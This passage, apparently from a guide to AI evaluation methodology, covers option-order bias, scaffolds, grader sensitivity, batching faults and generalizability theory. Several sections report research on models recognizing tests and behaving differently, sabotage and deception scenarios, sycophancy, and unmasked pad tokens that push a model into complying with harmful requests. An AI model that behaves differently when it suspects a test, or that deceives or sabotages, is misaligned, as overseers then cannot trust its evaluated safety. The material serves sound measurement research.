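Every symbol still appears once in each position, and now it also comes directly after each of the others exactly once.

An evaluator who can run the test only once can assign each of the four orders to a random quarter of the questions. This keeps the average score from depending on a single order, but it can't show which questions would get a different answer in another order.

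### Option order in early and current models

Order effects were large in early models. According to *Bits or permutations?*, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to choose options in certain positions, and that the labels A to D were one main cause. That year, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options. They suspected that order mattered most when a model was uncertain between its top two or three choices.

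Researchers still disagree about whether models prefer labels or positions. To test a model that favours the first option, (A), an evaluator can keep the options in place and reverse the labels, so that the first option becomes (D). If the model still favours the first option, it prefers the position. If it switches to the last option, which is now (A), it prefers the letter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work in which the label mattered more. Position mattered more in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions. The distinction matters for repairing a model, but an evaluator can counterbalance a test without knowing which matters more, because a Latin square puts every option in every position, along with that position's label.

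The best recent evidence on many models comes from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). Li, Li and colleagues ran the MMLU exam questions four times, putting every right answer at (A) in the first run, then at (B), (C) and (D) in the others. The table gives the spread in percentage points for four of their eight models.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with 5 examples | Step by step | Step by step, with 5 examples |
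|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The spread was usually smaller for larger models and with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2, however, was least stable when it reasoned step by step, with a spread of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that models with a built-in thinking mode are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested that mode on only two models, both from DeepSeek.

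*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) supports that conclusion for more of the leading models. Ku shuffled the answer options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong. Statistical tests put the effect within 2 points for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, scores this high leave little room for a bias to appear. According to *Bits or permutations?*, a 2026 experiment by Tamba could detect position bias only in models with a base accuracy between about 60% and 95%.

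Results from the weakest model Ku tested show why a repeat run is necessary. The model scored 56.7% before the shuffle and 57.5% after, but 308 questions changed between right and wrong. In a separate experiment with the order unchanged, it gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% of the questions. Most of the 308 changes may therefore have been random, which is how Ku interprets them.

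Reasoning may help less when there is no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in four small models that chose between economic options. When the models explained their reasoning first, the bias grew in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth. A model can work out the meaning of a warning symbol by reasoning, but if two gambles are about equally attractive, it may just find reasons to choose the one it saw first.

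Many safety tests ask for such judgments, so a random order is a useful precaution. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models choose among responses to imagined crises, and the researchers shuffled the responses for every run. Across 29,580 answers to the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first of the five positions 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%. A model unaffected by order would choose each 20% of the time. The preference is small but clearly not due to chance. With a fixed order, it would have favoured whichever response the researchers listed first.

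Reordering the options does not help when models can recognize the right answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* showed three models only the answer options for 400 legal questions. Averaging over all four positions of the right answer changed the models' scores by at most 2.2 points, so position could not explain how they recognized right answers without the questions.

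### Documents, worked examples and the place of the task

The position of relevant information in a long prompt also used to matter a great deal. In an early experiment that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 received a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Its accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when that document was in the middle. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 20 documents per question, putting the one with the answer in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th place. Most models still did somewhat worse when it was in the middle, but in English, accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points across positions for every model with at least 30 billion parameters.

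A spread that small could be mostly noise. At an accuracy of 70%, five independent samples of 500 questions, one for each position, would have an average spread of nearly 5 points even if position had no effect. Li and colleagues used the same questions in every position, which reduces the noise, but they don't report how much remains.

Worked examples are a bigger problem. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models rate 200 film-review sentences from very negative to very positive, with 25 rated examples in the prompt. They tested three changes separately: reversing the number scale so that 1 meant "very positive", reordering the examples, and moving all or half of the examples from before the test sentence to after it.

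Each of these changes altered some ratings from all ten models. Reversing the scale flipped 8.5% to 19.5% of the ratings, reordering the examples flipped 10% to 33%, and moving them flipped 13.5% to 61.5%. The last two ranges count a rating as flipped if it changed in any of several arrangements, so each rating had more chances to flip. Even so, placing the examples after the sentence lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 points, perhaps because the model failed to identify which sentence to rate.

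Wang and colleagues then measured the noise by running the same prompt twice with some randomness in the output. GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its ratings between identical runs and 10% when the scale was reversed. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale caused significantly more flips than repeating the prompt did. For the other four, 200 sentences were too few to tell whether it did. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the order or placement of the examples. They attribute those flips entirely to position because they had set the models to always choose the most probable output. However, commercial services can return slightly different answers even with that setting.

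Averaging over several orders of the examples is a modest remedy. It keeps the score from depending on one arbitrary order, but it doesn't make the model better at the task. When Wang and colleagues averaged a smaller model's predictions this way, its accuracy changed by about 1 point or less. Twenty-five examples have too many possible orders to test them all, so an evaluator might divide them into four blocks and rotate the blocks with a Latin square. Averaging is as necessary for a safety test that uses sample refusals as for a sentiment test, because a prompt that ends with five refusals may make the model more likely to refuse again. Order also affects graders that compare two answers.

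### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

An evaluator can also remove the options and let the model answer in its own words. Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how this affects safety scores, using five models and 220 matched items. The revised version of October 2026 gives these results, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
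|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not adopting the user's opinion to please them | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | Knowledge about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format shifted the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model looked safest. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy better than Claude Opus 4.6 in the multiple-choice version (57.1% versus 42.1%), but Opus did better in the open-ended version (75.0% versus 60.0%).

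These gaps don't isolate the effect of format, because the grader changed too. A program read the letter from each multiple-choice answer, while a language model judged the open-ended answers with separate instructions for each benchmark. If the judge was lenient about sycophancy, part of the 19.6 points came from the judge. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an informal account of the earlier results, Gringras argues that a lenient judge would also have raised the scores on the two knowledge tests, and those scores did not rise. This rules out a judge that is equally lenient about everything, but the judge could still have been lenient only about sycophancy, as the revised paper acknowledges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) shows that judges can have effects of this size. Changing only the judge's instructions moved the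 measured rate of harmful answers about copyright by 39.6 points. A cleaner experiment would rewrite each multiple-choice answer as a sentence and have the same judge mark both versions without knowing which was which.

Programs that extract the chosen letter from a model's answer can also pick the wrong one. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and in one of Gringras's experiments, taking the last letter it gave instead of an earlier one raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. Another program read the pronoun "I" as an answer option, which created most of a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. The gap fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the program. The BBQ result in the table has also been revised. The informal account gives 83.0% for multiple choice and the same 99.2% for open-ended answers, so the revision cut the gap from 16.2 points to 4.8.

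### How a scaffold lost the answer options

Gringras originally set out to study scaffolds, the software around a model that restructures its inputs and outputs. The main experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks, without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks were the three safety tests above and a set of requests that models should either answer or refuse. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, but added the sixth model later. The format comparison was exploratory, although Gringras also fixed its design in advance.

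| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | A second copy criticizes the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, "workers" answer the parts, and a final call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

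Gringras decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible. ReAct and multi-agent passed an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside that margin. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, since a small study can easily miss a large effect. But the equivalence holds only for the average over these benchmarks. On BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, the multi-agent scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, apparently because the critic pushed models towards "cannot be determined".

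Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, where they fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer choices when it passed questions to workers. A worker might receive "What do hazard symbols show?" without the four symbols the question asked about. Gringras traced 150 runs and found option markers in the inputs of 75 of the calls that split the question, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The final call still had the full question, but it had to choose an option using notes from workers that mostly hadn't received the options.

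Gringras then gave every worker the options and told it to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items each model answered safely.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
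| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing answer options probably explain much of the loss for four of the models and none of it for Llama 4. The added instruction may also have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that the options alone caused the improvement. The 7.3-point loss applies to people who use this scaffold on multiple-choice questions, but it is weak evidence that map-reduce makes a model less safe on requests without options.

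We can't settle that with the open-ended benchmark either, which mixes requests a model should answer with requests it should refuse. Its score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce, but a model should answer 375 of its 500 requests, so a scaffold that lowered every refusal rate by 10 points would raise the score by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. Something like this happened to Llama 4, whose refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

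### Opposite effects on two models

Map-reduce changed five models' average score on sycophancy by only 0.4 points, so a company that relied on the average would have missed large changes in individual models. (Gringras excluded Gemini because the provider had served the wrong version.) On the same 500 items, Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to sycophancy fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

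One possible explanation is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics or opinions to the workers. Opus included such details in half of its items. It resisted sycophancy 18.7% of the time on those items, compared with 46.0% on the rest. Llama 4 included them in about a quarter. But Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the models may have repeated the user's politics in items where they would have been more sycophantic anyway.

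Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build most of the testing software and was one of the models under test, so small choices about prompts or answer extraction may have favored it. Without Opus's results, the average loss from map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Leaving out Opus's scores doesn't remove any effect its design choices had on the other five models. Gringras says the strongest check would be to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

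## Finding out why a score moved

In the earlier example, a model's refusal rate fell from 90% to 78% when an unrelated article came first. The article may have changed the model's behaviour. But a software fault could also have fed the model the wrong input, the grader could have labelled similar responses differently, or the model could have recognized one version more easily as a test. It makes sense to check the software first, because a fault there can invalidate every later check. Regrading comes next because it reuses stored responses and takes little effort.

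| Possible cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | The score changes with the batch size or another technical setting | Run the same item alone and in a batch, and compare the outputs |
| Grader | Labels differ between responses that people find alike | Regrade the stored responses with one fixed grader, with and without the added text |
| Test recognition | The model mentions a test, or the score depends on how realistic the prompt looks | Keep the task fixed and vary the realism of its surroundings |
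| Change in the model's behaviour | The effect survives the other checks and recurs with new items | Change one property of the added text at a time |

Several causes can act at once, so one fault may not explain the whole change. If fixing it raises the score only from 78% to 82%, 8 points are still unexplained.

### Pad tokens and other software faults

People who run an open model on their own computers usually process several prompts at once in a *batch*. All prompts in a batch must be the same length, so the software adds pad tokens to the shorter ones. The model should never read these tokens, but it does read padding text such as novels and nonsense words.

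An *attention mask* hides the pad tokens. For each token it processes, a language model takes a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, a step called attention. The mask has a one or a zero for each token, and a zero sets that token's weight to zero. If a 20-token request shares a batch with a 500-token one, the software puts 480 pad tokens in front of the shorter request, whose mask should be 480 zeros followed by 20 ones. If the programmer forgets to pass the mask to Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library, the model can process the pad tokens as part of the request.

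Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, created this fault on purpose in ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by putting up to 128 unmasked pad tokens before each prompt. The models' internal representations, the numbers they compute at each layer, drifted from their normal values, most in the two Llama-2 models and the two smallest Qwen models. With only four pad tokens, both Llama-2 models and one of those Qwen models wrote much worse answers. Asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B returned nothing with 8 pad tokens and gibberish with 16. The two Gemma models maintained their answer quality throughout.

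The researchers tested bias and refusal only on Llama-3.1-8B. As they added pad tokens, its age bias tended to fall, while its bias about physical appearance in ambiguous situations rose until there were 16 tokens and then fell. With fewer than 32 pad tokens, it refused most of 200 harmful requests, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of them. Its ordinary answers did not become incoherent as some other models' did, so fluent output doesn't prove that the mask is working.

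These results show how much damage the fault can do but not how often it happens, and all ten models are old and small. Anyone comparing short and long prompts should still check for it, because it affects the short ones. Suppose a model declines 45 of 50 harmful requests, both with and without an article in front. If the software batches both kinds of prompt together without a mask, only the bare requests receive many pad tokens, and the model might decline just 30 of them. The article would then seem to raise the refusal rate from 60% to 90%, although it had no effect.

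To check for this, the evaluator runs a short item alone and then in a batch with a much longer one, with the model set to always pick the most probable next token. The short item's output should be the same both times. However, computers round numbers slightly differently for different batch sizes, which occasionally changes the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. It therefore helps to also compare the probabilities of the first output token, which rounding changes very slightly but a missing mask can change a lot. Customers of a commercial service can't control its batches, but they can repeat the same request at different times.

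Other settings need the same check. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable configurations. Its success rate varied from 71% to 85%, depending on the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), the numerical precision and the filter for unusual tokens. Changing only the precision lowered the rate from 77% to 71%. A gap that small could be noise. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%.

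They also found that mishandling a single whitespace token could cut an attack's success rate by 28%. Such tokens often disappear when software converts the output back into text, so an evaluator has to inspect the tokens themselves.

### Regrading the same responses

Once the input is correct, the evaluator can test the grader without rerunning the model. Suppose the original refusal rates, 90% without the article and 78% with it, came from a grader that received the whole prompt. The evaluator then gives the grader only each request and response. If it now labels 88% of the responses written after the article as refusals, and still 90% of the others, then 10 points of the 12-point drop came from the article's effect on the grader and 2 came from the responses. This test works only if the text hidden from the grader is irrelevant, unlike the monitor's report in the ransomware scenario.

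Joining texts together could change an early grader's verdict. In *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024) collected exchanges in which a small model answered harmful requests, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o score them from 1 (safe) to 5. For each grader, they took 50 exchanges that it had scored as unsafe (4 or 5) and joined them at random into 1,000 sets of four. GPT-3.5 scored 203 of its 1,000 sets as safe, even though it had scored every exchange in them as unsafe. GPT-4o did so for only two of its sets.

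GPT-4o did much worse when the order of the exchanges changed. The researchers built sets of 16 exchanges with mixed scores. GPT-4o rated about 80% of the sets safe when the safest exchanges came first, about 40% when the order was random, and 1% when the most harmful came first. The right verdict for a mixed set is debatable, but it shouldn't depend on the order of unrelated exchanges. A grader with this flaw could easily rate an agent safe if it does hours of honest work before committing fraud.

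The tests are still useful, even though the graders are out of date. An evaluator can repeat a response, join several responses that share a label, or shuffle a set of unrelated ones, and see whether the verdict changes.

Newer graders seem to be less affected by small amounts of irrelevant text. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to decide whether users' requests were safe. Some of the requests contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, and each came with a short explanation. The correct explanation raised the average score for agreement with human labels by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. An explanation from a different request caused no notable drop.

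This is reassuring about a stray sentence, but it is little evidence about a 100-page transcript. The average may again hide changes that cancel out. The graders also differed in how often they changed their verdicts, and Nemotron, a specialized safety grader, consistently changed them most often. According to *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), irrelevant context also destabilized graders that judge images. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that graders could rate the same answer differently when they also received other answers, with some becoming harsher and others more lenient.

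Alloula and colleagues also found that graders often ignored the definition of safety they were given. Two revised definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a multilingual set of requests, but the graders changed only 5% on average. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2 and removed any mention of safety, the graders followed the new definitions more than twice as well. An evaluator who rewrites a grader's instructions and gets the same score therefore hasn't cleared the grader, because it may be applying its own idea of safety either way. (Instructions do sometimes matter a great deal, as they did for the harmful answers about copyright mentioned earlier.)

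School testing offers a more encouraging example. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a system that gives scores from 1 to 5 to students' short written answers about workplace and study dilemmas. Walsh and Ivan changed 545 answers in ways that should not affect the score.

| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
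| None | 3.11 | |
| Add a sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restate the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.16 |

Random spelling errors made little difference until they affected more than about 30% of the characters. The system uses a language model to look for specific features of a good answer, then combines them with a simple formula, which may be why extra words did not raise scores. But the average answer was only 54 words long, and Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system. The stock phrase also points to a risk in refusal tests, where a grader might give credit for a polite phrase such as "I want to be careful here" even though it doesn't change what the model goes on to provide.

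All of these checks require the grader to stay the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 language models as essay graders and examined five version changes. All five changed grading severity, by up to 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An evaluator who graded responses to the bare prompts in March and to the padded ones in June should therefore regrade both sets with a single version.

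### When the model recognizes a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves more carefully because it recognizes a test, that recognition affects its score. This effect is construct-irrelevant variance unless the claim is about behaviour under test. Added text could raise or lower the score. A realistic work history might make a prompt look like ordinary use, while ten thousand nonsense words might make it look like an experiment.

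Models now often mention that they may be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues measured this for the British government's AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), using simulated research tasks that gave models a chance to commit sabotage. When the models reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. According to Forkast, a news site, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

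Developers and evaluators have discarded results because of this. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model had often said they were tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model for the same reason. OpenAI took a milder position in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

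A model's remark about being tested doesn't prove that its score is wrong. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model said it was being tested much more than earlier models did, but that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour. The absence of such remarks is even weaker evidence about whether a score is right. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make a model act more safely without mentioning a test.

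*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes evaluators who hid false labels in some of their tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or listed refusal as the desired behaviour, but it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. A few irrelevant words can therefore change a refusal rate. Recognizing a test may not have been the reason, though, because the labels also indicated that the task was dangerous or that the model should refuse.

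Models may not say when they recognize a test, so researchers also look for this awareness with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representations. But a probe can detect a prompt's layout instead of its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from users' real prompts, then varied purpose and layout separately. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

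| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real prompts in conversational form | 0% | 0% |
| Real prompts rewritten in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had clearly learned to recognize the layout. The better probe may not have learned what a test is either. Its training and test data came from the same four collections, so it could have learned to tell those collections apart instead. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test. A probe alone therefore can't show whether test recognition moved a safety score.

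A more informative comparison keeps the task fixed and changes how realistic its surroundings are. Souly and colleagues took records of real work their coworkers had done with the coding assistant Claude Code, had a language model summarize the tasks, and ran those tasks again in a simulated environment. They then showed models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The models still recognized the sabotage tasks as tests more often than the tasks from real work, even though both ran in the same simulated environment. The sabotage tasks themselves must therefore have revealed that they were tests, and a more realistic environment can't fix that. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion matters less if the same tasks also occur in real use, since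 they would arouse it there too. However, the comparison measures what models can recognize, not how recognition affects their behaviour.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' behaviour changed when test prompts were made to look more like real use. The researchers had a language model rewrite 371 role-play prompts and used a probe to choose the most realistic of seven rewrites. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 percentage points on average, while refusals rose by 12.8 points and honest answers by 12.6. But Claude Opus 4.1 gave more honest answers without refusing more, and the smallest model barely changed. The models behaved worse on the more test-like prompts, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better in tests than in real use.

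The rewrites may have changed more than realism. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague called Emily. In the rewritten version, a user who is competing with Emily for a promotion asks how to damage her reputation. The model has a better reason to refuse the second prompt, because the user wants help with a real deception, whereas lying in character deceives nobody. The researchers checked by hand whether all 371 rewrites kept the original intent, but this pair suggests that they accepted some important differences. By the probe's threshold, only 26.4% of the rewritten prompts looked realistic, up from 14.8%. Recognition may explain part of the change in behaviour, but probably not all of it.

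To check whether recognition explains the effect of an article, an evaluator can test the same request with and without it in a realistic setting and an obviously artificial one. Recognition is an unlikely explanation if the article lowers refusals by 12 points in both settings, but a serious possibility if it lowers them only in the artificial one. Telling the model it is talking to real users isn't enough to make a setting realistic, because *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that the wording of a prompt can override such a statement. Real conversations provide better material. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI took deidentified conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write a new final reply.

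### Copying words from the context

If the effect remains after these checks, the added text has probably changed how the model handles the request. Harmless versions of the tasks help separate a change in willingness from a loss of ability, but researchers have to examine the model's internals to explain either one.

One known mechanism is *contextual entrainment*, a bias towards tokens that have already appeared in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete simple facts, such as the continent on which Greece lies. If the prompt first stated that Japan is in Asia, the model gave "Asia" a higher probability. Words from unrelated facts also became more likely when they appeared in the prompt, as did a single random word such as "Promotion". Tokens that started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could become 10 to 100 times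 more likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

The researchers traced the bias to particular *attention heads*, the units that set how much weight the model gives to earlier tokens. For questions about capital cities, switching off 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads removed most of the effect. Without the distracting text, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among the model's possible next tokens. Adding the text raised it to about 38th, and switching off the heads lowered it to about 1,290th. Most of the model's other abilities hardly changed, so these heads seem to cause much of the copying.

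But the bias rarely changed the answer in that experiment. The correct capital ranked first on average, with or without the distracting text. A word whose probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, is still far less likely than a correct answer at 90%. Copying matters more when two answers are nearly tied, or when the added text contains one of them. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias also affects the opinions that models express, so it matters for evaluations of opinions and attitudes too.

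It is also unclear how widely these heads operate. Niu and colleagues found different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, from 30 for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines whether the bias depends on many separate circuits or on shared ones. Niu and colleagues studied only GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with at most 13 billion parameters, and they didn't test refusals.

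The experiments with nonsense words suggest that copying is not the whole explanation. Those words have almost nothing in common with the questions or answers, so a bias towards repeating them should not favour one real answer over another. They still changed answers in much larger and newer models. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify GPT-5.4's new mistakes on the exam questions where accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the mistakes were calculation errors, 24.7% involved the wrong rule, and 6.3% came from answering a different problem. Calculation errors don't look like copying from a list of nonsense words. The experiments don't rule out copying entirely, because fragments of those words may occasionally match fragments of an answer. Nobody has yet identified what else is responsible.

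An evaluator can test for copying without access to the model's internals. If an article about a bakery lowers refusals of the request for fake reviews, the evaluator can replace "review", "customer" and "star" in the article with other words and keep its length, position and style the same. If the effect disappears, the shared words were probably responsible, either because the model copied them or because they made the article seem relevant. Replacing the article with a shuffled list of random words can help distinguish these explanations. If a list containing "review", "customer" and "star" lowers refusals as much as the article did, and a list of the same length without them doesn't, copying becomes more likely, because a shuffled list has no subject that could make the request seem more acceptable.

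## Splitting score variation into its sources

An evaluator who has traced a 12-point drop in refusals to the words of one article still doesn't know how another article will affect refusals. Users may paste in thousands of different texts, too many to investigate individually. An evaluator can instead estimate how much scores vary between contexts, compare that with how much they vary between models, and work out how many contexts a test needs.

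The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out *generalizability theory* in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). It splits the single error term of classical test theory into separate sources of error. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, recommends it for comparing those sources and designing efficient tests.

### Models crossed with contexts and items

In this theory, the *object of measurement* is whatever is under test, here a language model. A *facet* is any condition of the measurement that could have been different, such as the item or the context. The design is *crossed* if every model answers every item in every context. An evaluator first runs a crossed pilot, called a G study, to estimate how much each source contributes to the variance. In a D ("decision") study, the evaluator then uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs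 would be before running them.

A refusal scores 1 and any other response scores 0. Each score is the overall average plus seven deviations, one for each row of the table below. If the deviations are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

| Component | Where the differences come from |
|---|---|
| σ²(m) | Some models refuse more than others, averaged over all contexts and items |
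| σ²(c) | Some contexts raise or lower every model's refusals |
| σ²(i) | Every model refuses some requests more often than others |
| σ²(mc) | A context lowers one model's refusals but leaves another's alone or raises them |
| σ²(mi) | One model is unusually lax about a particular request, such as the fake reviews |
| σ²(ci) | A murder in the text makes every model warier of violent requests but not of fraud |
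| σ²(mci,e) | Effects peculiar to one model, context and item, plus randomness in the response and its grading |

When the claim compares models, σ²(m) is the signal and σ²(mc) is the main concern with irrelevant context. Map-reduce had this kind of effect on sycophancy, making Claude Opus 4.6 score much worse and Llama 4 much better while the average hardly changed.

The last component combines the effect of pairing a particular request with a particular context and random error, because a single response can't separate them. If a model complies with one request in one context, the pairing may have a real effect, or the model may have complied by chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that only repeated runs can tell these apart. Each run has to generate a new response. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of graders, found that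 99.8% of the repeats had at first returned a saved copy of the first response, which made the random error look like zero.

### Estimating the components

As a simple example, suppose we test three models in three contexts, with enough items that differences between items and randomness in individual responses average out. The table gives their refusal rates.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Average |
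|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 79% | 84% | 85% |
| Model B | 82% | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| Model C | 78% | 71% | 76% | 75% |
| Average | 84% | 77% | 79% | 80% |

Model A refuses most on average, but an evaluator who tested only in context 2 would have ranked B first.

If each context affected all models equally, A's score in context 1 would be 89%, which is its own average plus the 4 points by which that context exceeds the overall average. The actual score is 92%, so 3 points are specific to this pairing of model and context. The squares of all nine such differences add up to 48. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives σ²(mc) = 12 squared points, a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

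The three models' averages have a variance of 25, but this overstates the real differences between models because each average covers only three contexts and so includes some chance variation. Subtracting 12/3 to correct for this leaves σ²(m) = 21. The same correction for the context averages gives σ²(c) = 13 − 4 = 9. With small samples, the subtraction can give a negative estimate, which analysts usually report as zero.

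### Ten contexts or ten times as many items

Anything that shifts every model equally cancels out when an evaluator compares models, so only the components that include m can distort the comparison. With n_c contexts and n_i items, the *relative error variance* is

σ²(rel) = σ²(mc)/n_c + σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(mci,e)/(n_c · n_i)

The *generalizability coefficient*, G, is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects stable differences between models:

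G = σ²(m)/(σ²(m) + σ²(rel))

For an invented example, let σ²(m) = 0.004, σ²(mc) = 0.002, σ²(mi) = 0.02 and σ²(mci,e) = 0.15, with scores running from 0 to 1. The models then have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and a typical context moves one model relative to the others by about 4.5 points. With one context and 300 items, the error variance is

0.002/1 + 0.02/300 + 0.15/300 = 0.00257

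and G is 0.004/0.00657, or 0.61. The table compares this with three other designs. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

| Design | Calls per model | Error variance | G | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 context, 300 items | 300 | 0.00257 | 0.61 | ±14 |
| 1 context, 3,000 items | 3,000 | 0.00206 | 0.66 | ±13 |
| 10 contexts, 30 items | 300 | 0.00137 | 0.75 | ±10 |
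| 10 contexts, 300 items | 3,000 | 0.00032 | 0.93 | ±5 |

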